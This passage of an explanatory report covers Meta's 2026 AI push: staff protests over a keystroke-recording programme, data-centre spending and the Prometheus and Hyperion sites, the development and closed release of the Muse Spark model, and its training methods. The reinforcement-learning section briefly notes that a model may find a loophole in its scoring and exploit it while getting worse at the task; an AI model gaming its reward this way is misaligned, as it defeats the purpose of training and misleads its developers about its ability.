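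Employees objected because they could not opt out at first and because the software could pick up private messages or other sensitive information along with their work. Meta said it had safeguards and would not use the data in performance reviews. The recordings were supposed to help AI do office work by itself, and the timing made matters worse, because Meta announced the programme within weeks of telling staff about the layoffs. By the day of the layoffs, more than 1,000 people had signed a petition against the programme, and some had put up flyers in the offices. Mack Ward, a software engineer, urged colleagues to sign in an internal post that more than 2,000 people liked.

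Meta made concessions on 2 June, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, according to a memo by Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in MSL, reported in Reuters' *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). The pause was of limited use to employees who objected to the whole programme, since they would have to renew it all day.

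Three weeks later, on 22 June, a Meta engineer warned in a security notice that data collected by the programme had been accessible to anyone in the company, which bore out employees' fears about privacy. The data spanned 45,000 database tables and included private conversations and "people and performance data", according to documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said the company had designed the programme carefully and had no indication that employees had improperly looked at the data. Meta suspended the recording the same day while it investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

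When Kan and colleagues called Meta's concessions "very minor" on 9 July, the programme had been suspended for more than two weeks. It was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Saba's engineers can write tasks without the recordings, but Meta lost a steady supply of realistic material that its competitors would have struggled to match.

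The agents Meta hoped to train this way were not yet ready to replace large numbers of staff. In August, Meta reportedly dropped a further restructuring, which would have cut thousands more jobs, because the AI was not good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*).

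## Data centres and computing power

In spring 2026 Meta was cutting 8,000 jobs while on course to spend nearly twice as much on data centres and equipment as the year before. Zuckerberg had recruited researchers partly by offering them more computing power per person than other labs had, and he wanted much larger models to follow Muse Spark.

### Capital spending

Capital spending is money a company puts into things it will use for years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. In January 2026, Meta (2026) reported capital spending of $72.2 billion for 2025, up from about $39 billion in 2024, and forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. That forecast still stood when Muse Spark came out on 8 April. At the end of April, Meta (2026) raised it to between $125 billion and $145 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive. Much of the increase would therefore buy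 no extra computing power.

In July Meta (2026) raised the lower end of the range to $130 billion. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta raised it again in October, to $135 billion. Meta had by then spent about $86 billion in nine months. To reach the bottom of the range, it would have to spend another $49 billion by the end of December, compared with $34.9 billion in the third quarter.

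Meta's business no longer brought in enough cash to pay for all this. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Long-term debt rose from $29 billion at the end of 2024 to $84 billion in June 2026.

These figures leave out much of the computing power that Meta rents, because cloud rental counts as a running cost. In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that it would both build data centres and sign contracts with cloud companies. In *Meta Compute*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) estimate that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of outside capacity in the first half of 2026, and that other companies now supply most of its new capacity. A gigawatt would power a city the size of San Diego, according to *Data Centers*, a directory kept by the research group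 Epoch AI. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors work at SemiAnalysis, which sells its estimates and projections to investors.

### Prometheus and Hyperion

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the first of Meta's gigawatt clusters. The site began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and Meta changed its plans in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). In March 2026, Meta expected Prometheus to reach 1 gigawatt by the end of the year (Meta, 2026).

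Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* follows the construction through satellite images, permits and other filings. Its estimates, last updated in October 2026, are for IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves.

| Date | IT power (megawatts) | State of the site |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 76 | first buildings running |
| January 2026 | 368 | six buildings running |
| May 2026 | 368 | first row of tents nearly built but not running |
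| August 2026 | 471 | four tents running |
| November 2026 (projected) | 676 | two gas plants and more tents running |
| July 2028 (projected) | 1,022 | last six tents running |

About 368 megawatts of IT power were therefore available when Muse Spark came out. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to a data centre's IT power, which brings the total to roughly 440 to 550 megawatts. The same adjustment raises the November projection to 810 to 1,010 megawatts, so Meta could come close to its one-gigawatt target if that figure includes overheads. If it covers only IT power, Meta would reach the target about a year and a half late on Epoch AI's timeline.

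Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis are far more optimistic and write that Prometheus is growing from about 1 gigawatt to more than 3 within two years. The estimates may differ partly because Epoch AI maps only the New Albany business park, while SemiAnalysis includes a more distant campus.

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will be larger. Meta plans 11 buildings on 2,700 acres and says the site could eventually grow to 5 gigawatts. In September 2025, the company expected the first capacity to come online in 2028. Workers began clearing the land in December 2024, and by April 2026 two buildings had roofs and much of their cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. No chips were running there then, or in late November.

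Epoch AI projects 1.1 gigawatts of IT power at Hyperion by the end of 2028 and 2.1 gigawatts a year later. These dates depend on when the local utility finishes its gas turbines. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast more than 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2027, a date that now looks too early. SemiAnalysis lists three other gigawatt-scale campuses under way, in Texas, Iowa and Indiana.

### Where Meta trained Muse Spark

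Meta does not appear to have said where it trained Muse Spark. Hyperion, which Meta named at the launch only as support for later models, had no working chips, so Meta could not have trained the model there. Meta may have used Prometheus for at least the last months of training, because six buildings there were running by January.

Meta also had plenty of older capacity. In *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025), a Meta researcher put the computing power of its Nvidia chips at the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s. The chips were spread over dozens of data centres, but one cluster had 129,000 H100s. Meta emptied five working data centres to make room for that cluster, according to a company history of its infrastructure (Meta, 2025). Behemoth had trained on 32,000 chips, so Meta could have trained another model on that scale without any of the new sites. It did use Prometheus for a later model,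 Muse Wonder.

### What Meta gives up with tents

An ordinary Meta data centre building can draw only a few tens of megawatts, so reaching a gigawatt takes dozens of them. Meta's older buildings are also poorly suited to the newest chips. A set of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips fills two racks and uses about 140 kilowatts. The buildings have no central liquid cooling, so Meta had to add four racks of cooling equipment for every two racks of chips.

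To add capacity faster, Meta began putting chips in what it calls weatherproof tents, which are very light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules. Patel and colleagues say xAI, which had built a data centre in Memphis unusually quickly, inspired the change.

The tents have no backup diesel generators, so they are less protected against power cuts. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the design as a deliberate exchange of redundancy for speed. Patel and colleagues thought Meta might have to stop some work on the hottest summer days. Interruptions are tolerable during training because engineers lose only the work since they last saved the model and the time to restart, whereas an outage at a data centre running Instagram would affect users immediately.

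The tents went up quickly. City permits show that Meta started the southern row between April and August 2025, according to Baxtel's *Meta*, and four of its six tents were running by the end of August 2026. The first conventional building at Prometheus took three and a half years from land clearing to operation, though Meta changed the plans partway through.

Electricity then became the bottleneck. The local grid could not supply enough, so Meta turned to on-site gas plants, two of them with a capacity of 200 megawatts each. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished in August but had no power. Epoch AI used infrared drone video to work out which tents were running. It showed heat coming from the roof vents of four southern tents but not from those of the other two. Epoch AI's evidence indicates that Prometheus was not running in tents before the summer of 2026, although Fierce Network's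 *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes it as "up and running" in them. The capacity available in April was all in ordinary buildings.

### One cluster on six campuses

Prometheus consists of 27 data centres on six campuses, according to Kan and colleagues. Five of the campuses are within 6 kilometres of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometres away. Supplying and cooling hundreds of megawatts in one place is difficult, so Meta spread the cluster out and connected the parts with optical fibre.

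In pretraining, thousands of chips work on one model in step. Each handles a share of the model or the data, and they exchange results before continuing. A single slow chip holds up all the others, as Meta's engineers found in 2022 when they scaled training jobs from 128 chips to 4,000. A slow connection has the same effect.

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Over 80 kilometres, the shortest possible delay is

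80 km / 200,000 km per second = 0.0004 seconds, or 400 microseconds

Within one region of the network, which fits in a single room, a message takes only 1 to 10 microseconds. Buying more fibre would let Meta carry more data, but would not reduce the time light takes to travel through it.

Communication delays slow a model more when its chips exchange data more often. Suppose a model has 100 layers and engineers split each layer across several chips, which exchange results twice per layer. One pass through the model then needs 200 exchanges, one after another. These take 1 millisecond in total if each takes 5 microseconds, but 80 milliseconds if each takes 400 microseconds, and the chips then spend most of their time waiting. Chips that share a layer therefore have to be close together.

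Engineers can also run several copies of the whole model on different data. The copies need to combine their updates only once per training step, which may last several seconds, so the delay matters less. But the updates are large. At two bytes per parameter, an update for a model with 400 billion parameters comes to 800 gigabytes.

Meta added a layer of switches to carry such traffic between the networks of different buildings and campuses (Meta, *Building Prometheus*, 2026). The chips in a building can typically produce about 4.5 times as much traffic as their links to this layer can carry, so software has to keep most communication local. Kan and colleagues put the planned capacity of the hub that joins the campuses at about 22 petabits (22 million gigabits) per second.

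Long cables need special switches too. When a switch is nearly full, it signals the sender to pause. The signal takes 400 microseconds to travel 80 kilometres, and data already in the cable keeps arriving for another 400 after that. On a link carrying 800 gigabits per second, the switch needs room for

800 gigabits per second × 0.0008 seconds = 0.64 gigabits, or 80 megabytes

Meta uses switches with unusually large memories for these connections, because otherwise they would lose data.

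Kan and colleagues conclude that pretraining can run synchronously within one region, but work across distant sites has to be asynchronous, meaning the sites do not wait for one another. Meta seems to want more than that. It wrote in 2025 that it was adapting its software for "long-distance training" across separate data centres, though it did not say which stages of training it meant.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is much easier to spread across distant sites. Much of the computation goes into independent attempts at tasks. A remote site needs a copy of the model and some tasks. Its chips may work on an attempt for minutes and then send back only text and a score, so a delay of 400 microseconds makes no practical difference. The main site uses the results to improve the model and sends out new weights from time to time.

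But the remote copies are always slightly out of date. Attempts by an older version are a less reliable guide to how the current one should change, so engineers have to limit the lag. If they do, even very distant sites can contribute to the same model. Kan and colleagues say Meta plans to connect campuses up to 2,000 kilometres apart, where the delay is at least 10 milliseconds.

A gigawatt spread over six campuses may be less useful for pretraining than a gigawatt in one place. If so, Hyperion should suit pretraining better, since all its buildings share a site and SemiAnalysis expects the largest to use 400 megawatts each.

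### Computing power for advertising

Advertising brought in $196 billion of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025, and it also depends on AI. Facebook once ranked mainly posts from a user's friends, typically a few hundred people. For short videos, it has to choose for each user from everything that people have uploaded. Meta built its first AI clusters, of about 4,000 chips each, to train the models that make these recommendations. It has since designed its own chips, which it uses mainly for advertising.

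Meta's spending forecasts do not separate its core business from MSL. In early 2025 the company told investors that most of that year's capital spending supported the core business, in a statement quoted by Patel and colleagues. By July 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that most of the additional capacity was going to MSL. They also thought Meta saw room to make its advertising models more than ten times as complex, so advertising will keep competing with MSL for chips.

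Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, but a significant part of it will serve recommendations and generated advertisements. When they count only certain large sites as MSL's, they project that its training capacity will be comparable to that of the other two labs through 2027.

The investment is also less risky because Meta can use the chips for advertising or rent them out if MSL's models disappoint. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that renting out 200 megawatts of computing capacity could earn $10 billion a year at the prices SpaceX charges for short-term access. A short contract would let Meta take the chips back when its researchers needed them. Kan and colleagues would regard a long contract with no right to take them back early as a sign that Meta was giving up on catching OpenAI and Anthropic.

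## Avocado: the model in development and the decision to keep it closed

Avocado was Meta's internal codename for Muse Spark, as the news site Capital Brief noted at the launch. TBD Lab, Wang's group within Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), developed the model between the summer of 2025 and April 2026. Meta published almost nothing about the work at the time, so this account relies mostly on leaked memos, unnamed employees and a few remarks by executives.

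### When the work began

In January 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told reporters at Davos that the lab's models were "basically six months into the work, not quite even", Dastin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*. On 8 April, Meta wrote that it had rebuilt its AI stack "over the last nine months". When it announced a larger model on 12 October, Meta wrote in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it had begun "a ground-up overhaul" of its AI efforts fourteen months earlier.

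| Statement | Date | Implied start |
|---|---|---|
| Bosworth: not quite six months | 21 January 2026 | soon after 21 July 2025 |
| Meta: nine months | 8 April 2026 | about 8 July 2025 |
| Meta: fourteen months | 12 October 2026 | about 12 August 2025 |

The company's two dates are five weeks apart. They seem to refer to the same work, because Meta also used the phrase "ground-up overhaul" in its technical post in April. Meta may have counted from different events. Zuckerberg announced MSL on 30 June 2025, a little over nine months before the launch, and Wang split the division into four groups on 19 August, almost fourteen months before the October post. Or Meta may have rounded. A start in late July fits Bosworth's remark best and would put each of the other two figures off by only two or three weeks.

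Avocado took nine months if the work began in early July and about eight if it began in mid-August, so the choice of start date makes little difference to the estimate of Meta's speed.

### Expectations in December

The codename became public on 9 December 2025. According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), many people at Meta had expected the model before the end of the year, but its release was now planned for the first quarter of 2026. The team was still running tests to make sure the model would be well received. A Meta spokesperson replied that training was "going according to plan" and that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". Both accounts could be accurate, since employees' expectations may not have matched the official schedule.

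Other reports that month gave later or less precise dates. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) put the release in the spring. Wang told employees at an internal question-and-answer session that Avocado would be released in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. He also said that Avocado was meant to excel at programming. Mango was a separate model for images and video.

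CNBC's sources said that 70-hour weeks had become normal in Meta's AI groups, and Zuckerberg was reportedly spending much of his time with TBD Lab. The lab's members did not use Workplace, the internal social network where Meta employees had traditionally discussed their projects, so colleagues in other departments had little chance to follow Avocado's progress.

### What Meta's managers said in January

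Meta had finished pretraining Avocado by 20 January 2026, the date Times of AI gives for a memo by Megan Fu, a product manager at MSL. The Information obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* summarises its report. Fu called Avocado the company's most capable base model so far. She wrote that it beat the best freely available base models and could compete with leading models that had already been post-trained in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance. She put its computing efficiency at ten times Maverick's and a hundred times Behemoth's.

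Bosworth said at Davos the next day that the lab had delivered its first important models internally that month. He called them "very good" but did not name them. He also warned that a lab generally had "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" before people could use a model.

Zuckerberg was more cautious. He told analysts in late January he expected the first model to be "good but, more importantly, show the rapid trajectory we're on", The American Bazaar reported. Attentive investors could already tell that Meta did not expect Avocado to beat its rivals.

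### The March delay

On 12 March the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado from mid-March to at least May. The newspaper's three sources said the model had done worse than the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3, which had come out the previous November. Meta was already planning a successor, codenamed Watermelon.

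Rajan, Nair and Paul reported for Reuters that day that a person familiar with the matter had made the same comparison with Gemini and said the launch would slip to May or June. This makes the delay fairly well supported, although Reuters and the New York Times may have spoken to some of the same people. Meta did not deny the delay. A spokesperson repeated Zuckerberg's words from January and said the company was excited to show people its work "very soon".

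The disappointing results are consistent with Fu's memo. She had praised the model's knowledge, perception and handling of languages, while the New York Times reported weaknesses in reasoning, programming and writing, which depend more on post-training. Her most favourable comparison was also with free base models rather than the best closed ones. Avocado could be a large improvement for Meta and still be several months behind Google.

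Meta released the model on 8 April, more than three weeks after the mid-March date but earlier than either news organisation had predicted. The release missed the first-quarter target by eight days but met Wang's target of the first half of the year. Meta does not appear to have explained why the model was ready before May. The team may have improved it quickly, or Zuckerberg may have decided to accept its weaknesses. There is some support for the second explanation. Kahn reported that Meta admitted at the launch that the model still had gaps in coding, the skill Wang had emphasised in December, and in long tasks for AI agents.

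The New York Times also reported that leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run the company's AI products but had not reached a decision. Licensing would have let Meta improve its assistant while the lab kept working on Avocado, but Meta would have had to pay Google for the technology that Zuckerberg had spent billions trying to build. He had backed Llama partly because he did not want to depend on another company's AI.

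Reuters attributed the licensing talks to the New York Times and did not confirm them with its own source. TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased software features, reported some weaker evidence in *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more*. It found signs in the Meta AI interface that Meta was sending some requests to Gemini, as well as an internal menu with several versions of Avocado, including one with nine billion parameters. Meta could have been using Gemini only for comparison, so these signs do not show that the two companies had a licensing deal. A deal was plausible, though, because Meta had already used models from Black Forest Labs and Midjourney in Vibes, its feed of AI-generated videos.

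### Other companies' models in Avocado's training

Bloomberg's December story also said that TBD Lab was using several outside models to train Avocado. The Decoder names them as Gemma from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. All three have open weights, so Meta could run them on its own computers without showing its data to a competitor.

The summaries of Bloomberg's report do not make clear how Meta used the outside models. The obvious use would be distillation, the method by which Maverick had learned from Behemoth. A developer who cannot see the other model's probabilities can train on its written answers instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta later used distillation to make its small Glimmer models from Muse Spark. But developers also use outside models to write practice problems, sort web pages and grade answers, so the summaries do not establish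 that Avocado was a copy of Qwen.

Meta does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied using the models. Its statement to CNBC the day before was only about the schedule. The inclusion of Qwen, reported in *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* (Sun, 2025), was awkward for Zuckerberg, who had warned about censorship in Chinese AI.

Wang later wrote, at the launch, that Meta had rebuilt its stack "from scratch", with "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines". If Bloomberg was right about the help from outside models, that description is harder to take literally. A new data pipeline can include another company's model, but a model trained that way also depends on work done outside Meta.

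### Why Meta closed the weights

In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI was "quickly closing the gap" with closed models. A year later, the leaders of the new lab were questioning Meta's open-source policy and favoured a more powerful closed model. Meta said its position was "unchanged", but that same month Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had devoted a whole section of his opening remarks to Llama on Meta's January 2025 earnings call, but mentioned the name once on the October call.

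Zuckerberg publicly cited safety as the reason for keeping Avocado closed. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can retrain it to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The Next Web (2026) interpreted his July statement as reconsidering the policy he had defended in 2024. The risk is real, but it does not fully explain the decision, because Avocado was weaker than several competitors and Meta wanted to open later versions, which would presumably be more capable.

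The commercial reasons are more convincing. Bloomberg's sources said Meta wanted a model it could sell access to. By early 2026 Zuckerberg was planning record spending on computing, and investors wanted to know what they would get for it. Selling access would give Meta a source of revenue besides advertising.

However, Meta was slow to collect that revenue. At launch, it offered outside access to Muse Spark only to selected partners, in a private preview, and gave no price. Kahn pointed out that this made the model even more closed than rivals' paid models, which any customer could use. Meta built a broader business around its models only later, and by October it was offering Muse Wonder to developers and subscribers.

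Competition was another consideration. CNBC's sources said some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek's R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture. DeepSeek had also built some of its smaller R1 models directly on Llama, which was a normal use of open weights. The complaint seems inconsistent with reports that Meta was training Avocado with help from Qwen and other open models.

Closing the weights would not have prevented all of this copying. Meta had published a paper describing Llama 3's architecture in detail, and a competitor could follow it without downloading anything. To keep its designs private, Meta would also have to publish less research. Closed weights do stop rivals from building directly on the model, and they make distillation harder because outsiders can see only its answers.

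The old policy of giving models away had also lost much of its value, which depended on developers preferring Llama. After Llama 4, support for the policy weakened inside Meta, and developers increasingly chose Chinese models. Meta would have been giving away an expensive model in a market it no longer led. By late 2025, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, according to VentureBeat.

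### What developers stood to lose

Developers had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times by early 2026, at a rate of about a million a day. Many had built products on the assumption that Meta would keep supplying better versions. VentureBeat found developers sceptical of the move to a closed model, though some accepted it as necessary after Llama 4. Others accused Meta of "closing the gates" as soon as it had a competitive reasoning model.

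Their objection was partly about money. VentureBeat writes that companies running Llama themselves paid 88% less than they would have paid for a closed model. The saving must vary widely, since a company has to pay for its chips even when they are idle. Running a model themselves also let companies adapt it to their needs and keep using the same version for as long as they liked, whereas the owner of a closed model can change its price or withdraw it.

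Meta could not take away the models that developers already had. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the current Llama models would "continue to be available as open source" but did not say whether Meta would make new ones. Newer Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, had already overtaken Maverick in general knowledge and coding, so developers who wanted up-to-date open weights had a good reason to leave Llama, and Meta would find it harder to win them back once they had switched.

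Meta suggested it might return to open weights, though some of its statements were firmer than others. In its announcement, the company said only that it "hoped" to open future versions. Wang wrote of "plans" to do so, and Zuckerberg said on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Developers had to wait six months for a large open-weight model, until Meta announced the release of its weights on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

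## The nine-month rebuild of model training

Meta described Llama 3 in a long research paper that covers everything from its data mixture to chip faults, but explained how it trained Muse Spark in a few paragraphs of its technical post of 8 April 2026. There, Meta named the main change to pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time reasoning, and reported a result for each.

Meta withheld most of what outsiders would need to check those results. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, from systems-analysis.ru, adds the type and number of chips, the total training compute and the length of the final run to that list. Meta did say that more than 1,000 physicians helped curate health examples, and that it filtered the pretraining data to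 make the model more likely to refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons.

Meta had started work on the model by August 2025 and finished pretraining by the end of December, according to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). It therefore had only about five months to choose a new recipe (the combination of model design, training procedure and data), test it on small models and complete the large run. An internal memo from January already described the model as ten times as efficient as Maverick, so the gain Meta announced in April dates from this period. Post-training presumably took most of the remaining three months.

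The model reportedly kept some code and datasets from Llama 4, so the rebuild was less complete than Wang's phrase "from scratch" suggests. Wang first discussed the model at length in May 2026 on the Core Memory podcast, whose hosts list "the vast amount of work Meta still has to do" among the topics. Current and former employees remembered a difficult start, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes as "early research challenges".

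### How small models produced the tenfold figure

Meta's researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law to the results to measure the combined effect of the changes to architecture, optimization and data selection. They then compared the compute each recipe needs to reach a given level of performance. Meta reported that the new recipe needs "over an order of magnitude less compute" than Llama 4 Maverick.

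A simplified scaling law shows how such a figure comes about. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Suppose that it depends on the training compute C like this:

loss = A × C^(−0.05)

The number A stands for the quality of the recipe. If the old recipe has an A of 32, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs gives a loss of 32 × 0.0631, or about 2.02. Now suppose that the new recipe lowers A by 11%, to 28.5. A run of only 10²³ FLOPs then gives 28.5 × 0.0708, which is also about 2.02. The new recipe has reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute. In general, the share of the old compute that the new recipe needs is

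(new A / old A)^(1/0.05) = 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.097

An 11% improvement reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten because the curve is so flat. Developers have to multiply the compute many times over to reduce the loss a little, so a method that achieves the same reduction saves a great deal of compute. The flat curve also magnifies errors in estimating A. If A had fallen by 10%, the saving would be about eightfold, and if it had fallen by 12%, nearly thirteenfold.

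Real curves can be even flatter. Magic, a startup that trains coding models, published some of its curves in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). They measure loss in bits per byte, roughly the information a model would need to reconstruct each byte of a text. This unit allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. When Magic increased the compute for its newest recipe about tenfold, the loss on private code fell from 0.202 to 0.194, or 4%. On such a curve, a tenfold saving in compute corresponds to a very small difference in how well two models predict code.

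Meta did not say how much each of its three improvements contributed. Such improvements multiply, so no single one has to be large. Three changes that each make training 2.2 times as efficient together make it more than ten times as efficient, and so do 25 changes of 10% each. Magic described its own progress as the product of "tens of changes", and Meta's may have been similar.

The tenfold figure does not mean that Muse Spark took a tenth of the compute that Maverick did. A company with a better recipe can train an equally good model with less compute, or use the same amount and get a better model. In the invented example, using the full 10²⁴ FLOPs with the new recipe lowers the loss to 1.80. Meta was trying to catch up with stronger competitors, so it had good reason to choose the better model, but it has not published Muse Spark's total training compute.

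The comparison also depends on small models reliably predicting how large ones will perform. If the new recipe's curve is slightly flatter than the old one's, the compute saving shrinks as the models grow. For example, if the new exponent were 0.045 instead of 0.05, a tenfold saving at 10²¹ FLOPs would be only fivefold at 10²⁴. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help big ones. It therefore tests each idea on three models whose compute spans a factor of 100, and keeps it only if the fitted curve suggests it will help at full scale.

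The Llama 3 team had earlier extrapolated from small models across a factor of nearly 4,000 and was only slightly too pessimistic about the large model's score. Llama 4's developers reportedly skipped much of this testing, so its return is an important part of the rebuild, regardless of the exact size of the gain. But Meta's written account omits the number of small models, their sizes and the performance measure, so outsiders cannot judge how far the researchers had to extrapolate this time.

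### A weak baseline

Maverick was an easy model to beat. It trailed DeepSeek's V3 when it came out, and by April 2026 it was a year old. Some of the tenfold gain must therefore come from catching up with methods that competitors already used.

Meta's second comparison is more useful but vaguer. The company wrote that the improvement makes Muse Spark "significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison", but it did not name those models or give a number. Magic puts Muse Spark's gain over Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 3.3 times. Meta had not released Muse Spark's base model, so Magic could hardly have tested it directly, and the figure probably rests on Meta's own results.

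If both numbers refer to roughly the same kind of test, they allow a rough division of the gain:

10 / 3.3 ≈ 3

Kimi K2's recipe was then about three times as efficient as Maverick's, so Meta needed a threefold improvement to match it. A further 3.3-fold improvement put Meta ahead. Measured multiplicatively, about half of the rebuild was catching up, though the rest was still a real achievement for a group less than a year old. Moonshot was also improving, and Magic puts its newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 2.5 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, which would leave Meta's April recipe only about 30% ahead.

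The training compute of the two older models supports this reading. Magic calculates that Kimi K2 used about 2.95 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. If Maverick was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its 17 billion active parameters imply about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Meta and Moonshot would then have used nearly the same amount of compute, but Moonshot got the better model.

Meta's tenfold gain over Maverick may be understated. Maverick learned partly from Behemoth, through distillation, and Behemoth took far more compute to train. If Meta counted only the compute for Maverick's own training, and the new recipe had no similar help, the real gain is larger than tenfold. Meta did not explain how it treated Behemoth's compute.

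The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of baseline. Magic compared its newest recipe with four open-weight base models on three kinds of text it had kept out of its training data. The figures show how many times less compute Magic's recipe needed to match each model.

| Base model | Private computer code | Recent research papers | Worked mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
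| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic was advertising its own work, but its figures show how much a company can change its multiplier by choosing the test. Its recipe was 15 times as efficient as Nvidia's Nemotron on worked mathematics problems and 47 times as efficient on code. On research papers alone, its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 21 times in mathematics to 120 times in computer science. Meta's "more than ten times" is believable, because Maverick was weak and Meta's recipe also beat better models, but it is not a precise measurement.

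None of this shows how Meta compares with the best laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies Meta most wanted to catch, do not release their base models, so the models "available for comparison" do not include theirs.

### Reinforcement learning without the crashes

Large-scale RL is, in Meta's words, "notoriously prone to instability". In pretraining the text is fixed, but in RL the model produces its own training material, so one bad update leads to worse attempts, which lead to further bad updates. The model may also find a loophole in the scoring and get better at exploiting it while getting worse at the task. The Llama 3 team had avoided such methods for this reason. Meta said that its new stack "delivers smooth, predictable gains" and published charts to support this.

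The charts use two measures. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. Pass@16 is the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a particular problem each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

pass@16 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

Three invented models show why researchers need both.

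| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on every problem | 20% | 97% |
| B | 40% on half the problems, none on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| C | 90% on half the problems, none on the rest | 45% | 50% |

Models A and B have the same pass@1 score, but A can solve almost any problem if it tries often enough, while B will never solve half of them. This difference affects further training because RL strengthens successful attempts, and B produces none on that half.

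If A turned into C during training, its pass@1 would more than double, but it would lose the ability to solve half of the problems. A developer who watched only pass@1 would miss that loss. It can happen when RL makes a model rely on the few methods that have worked best and drop the rest.

Meta's charts show both measures rising on the training tasks. The company concluded that RL was making the model more reliable "without compromising reasoning diversity". The charts rule out the kind of narrowing in the example, at least for the training tasks as a whole. They are weaker evidence that the model uses a variety of methods, because a model that always uses the same method but makes random slips can also have a high pass@16.

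The rise was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training steps added the same number of points to the score. In each step, the model attempts a batch of tasks and the software updates the model's parameters. If a model scores 40% after 100 steps and 50% after 1,000, a log-linear trend would take it to 60% after 10,000. Engineers can use the trend to forecast the score from a longer run and decide whether the run is worth the money. But every further ten points takes ten times as many steps as the last ten, and the trend has to flatten before the score reaches 100%.

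Training steps are also an imperfect measure of compute. If the model writes twice as many tokens per attempt late in training, a late step uses about twice as much compute as an early one. On some tests, Muse Spark's reasoning got longer, then shorter, then longer again, so a curve that looks smooth when plotted against steps might look less smooth when plotted against FLOPs.

A model can do better on its training tasks by memorizing the answers, so Meta also charted Muse Spark's accuracy during RL on tasks it had never trained on. Accuracy rose smoothly there too. Meta takes this as proof that the gains "predictably generalize", which is fair for tasks that resemble the training tasks. Meta does not say what the held-out tasks were. If most of them were mathematics problems, for instance, the result would be little evidence of how well the model handles long programming jobs, where Meta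 admitted it was still weak.

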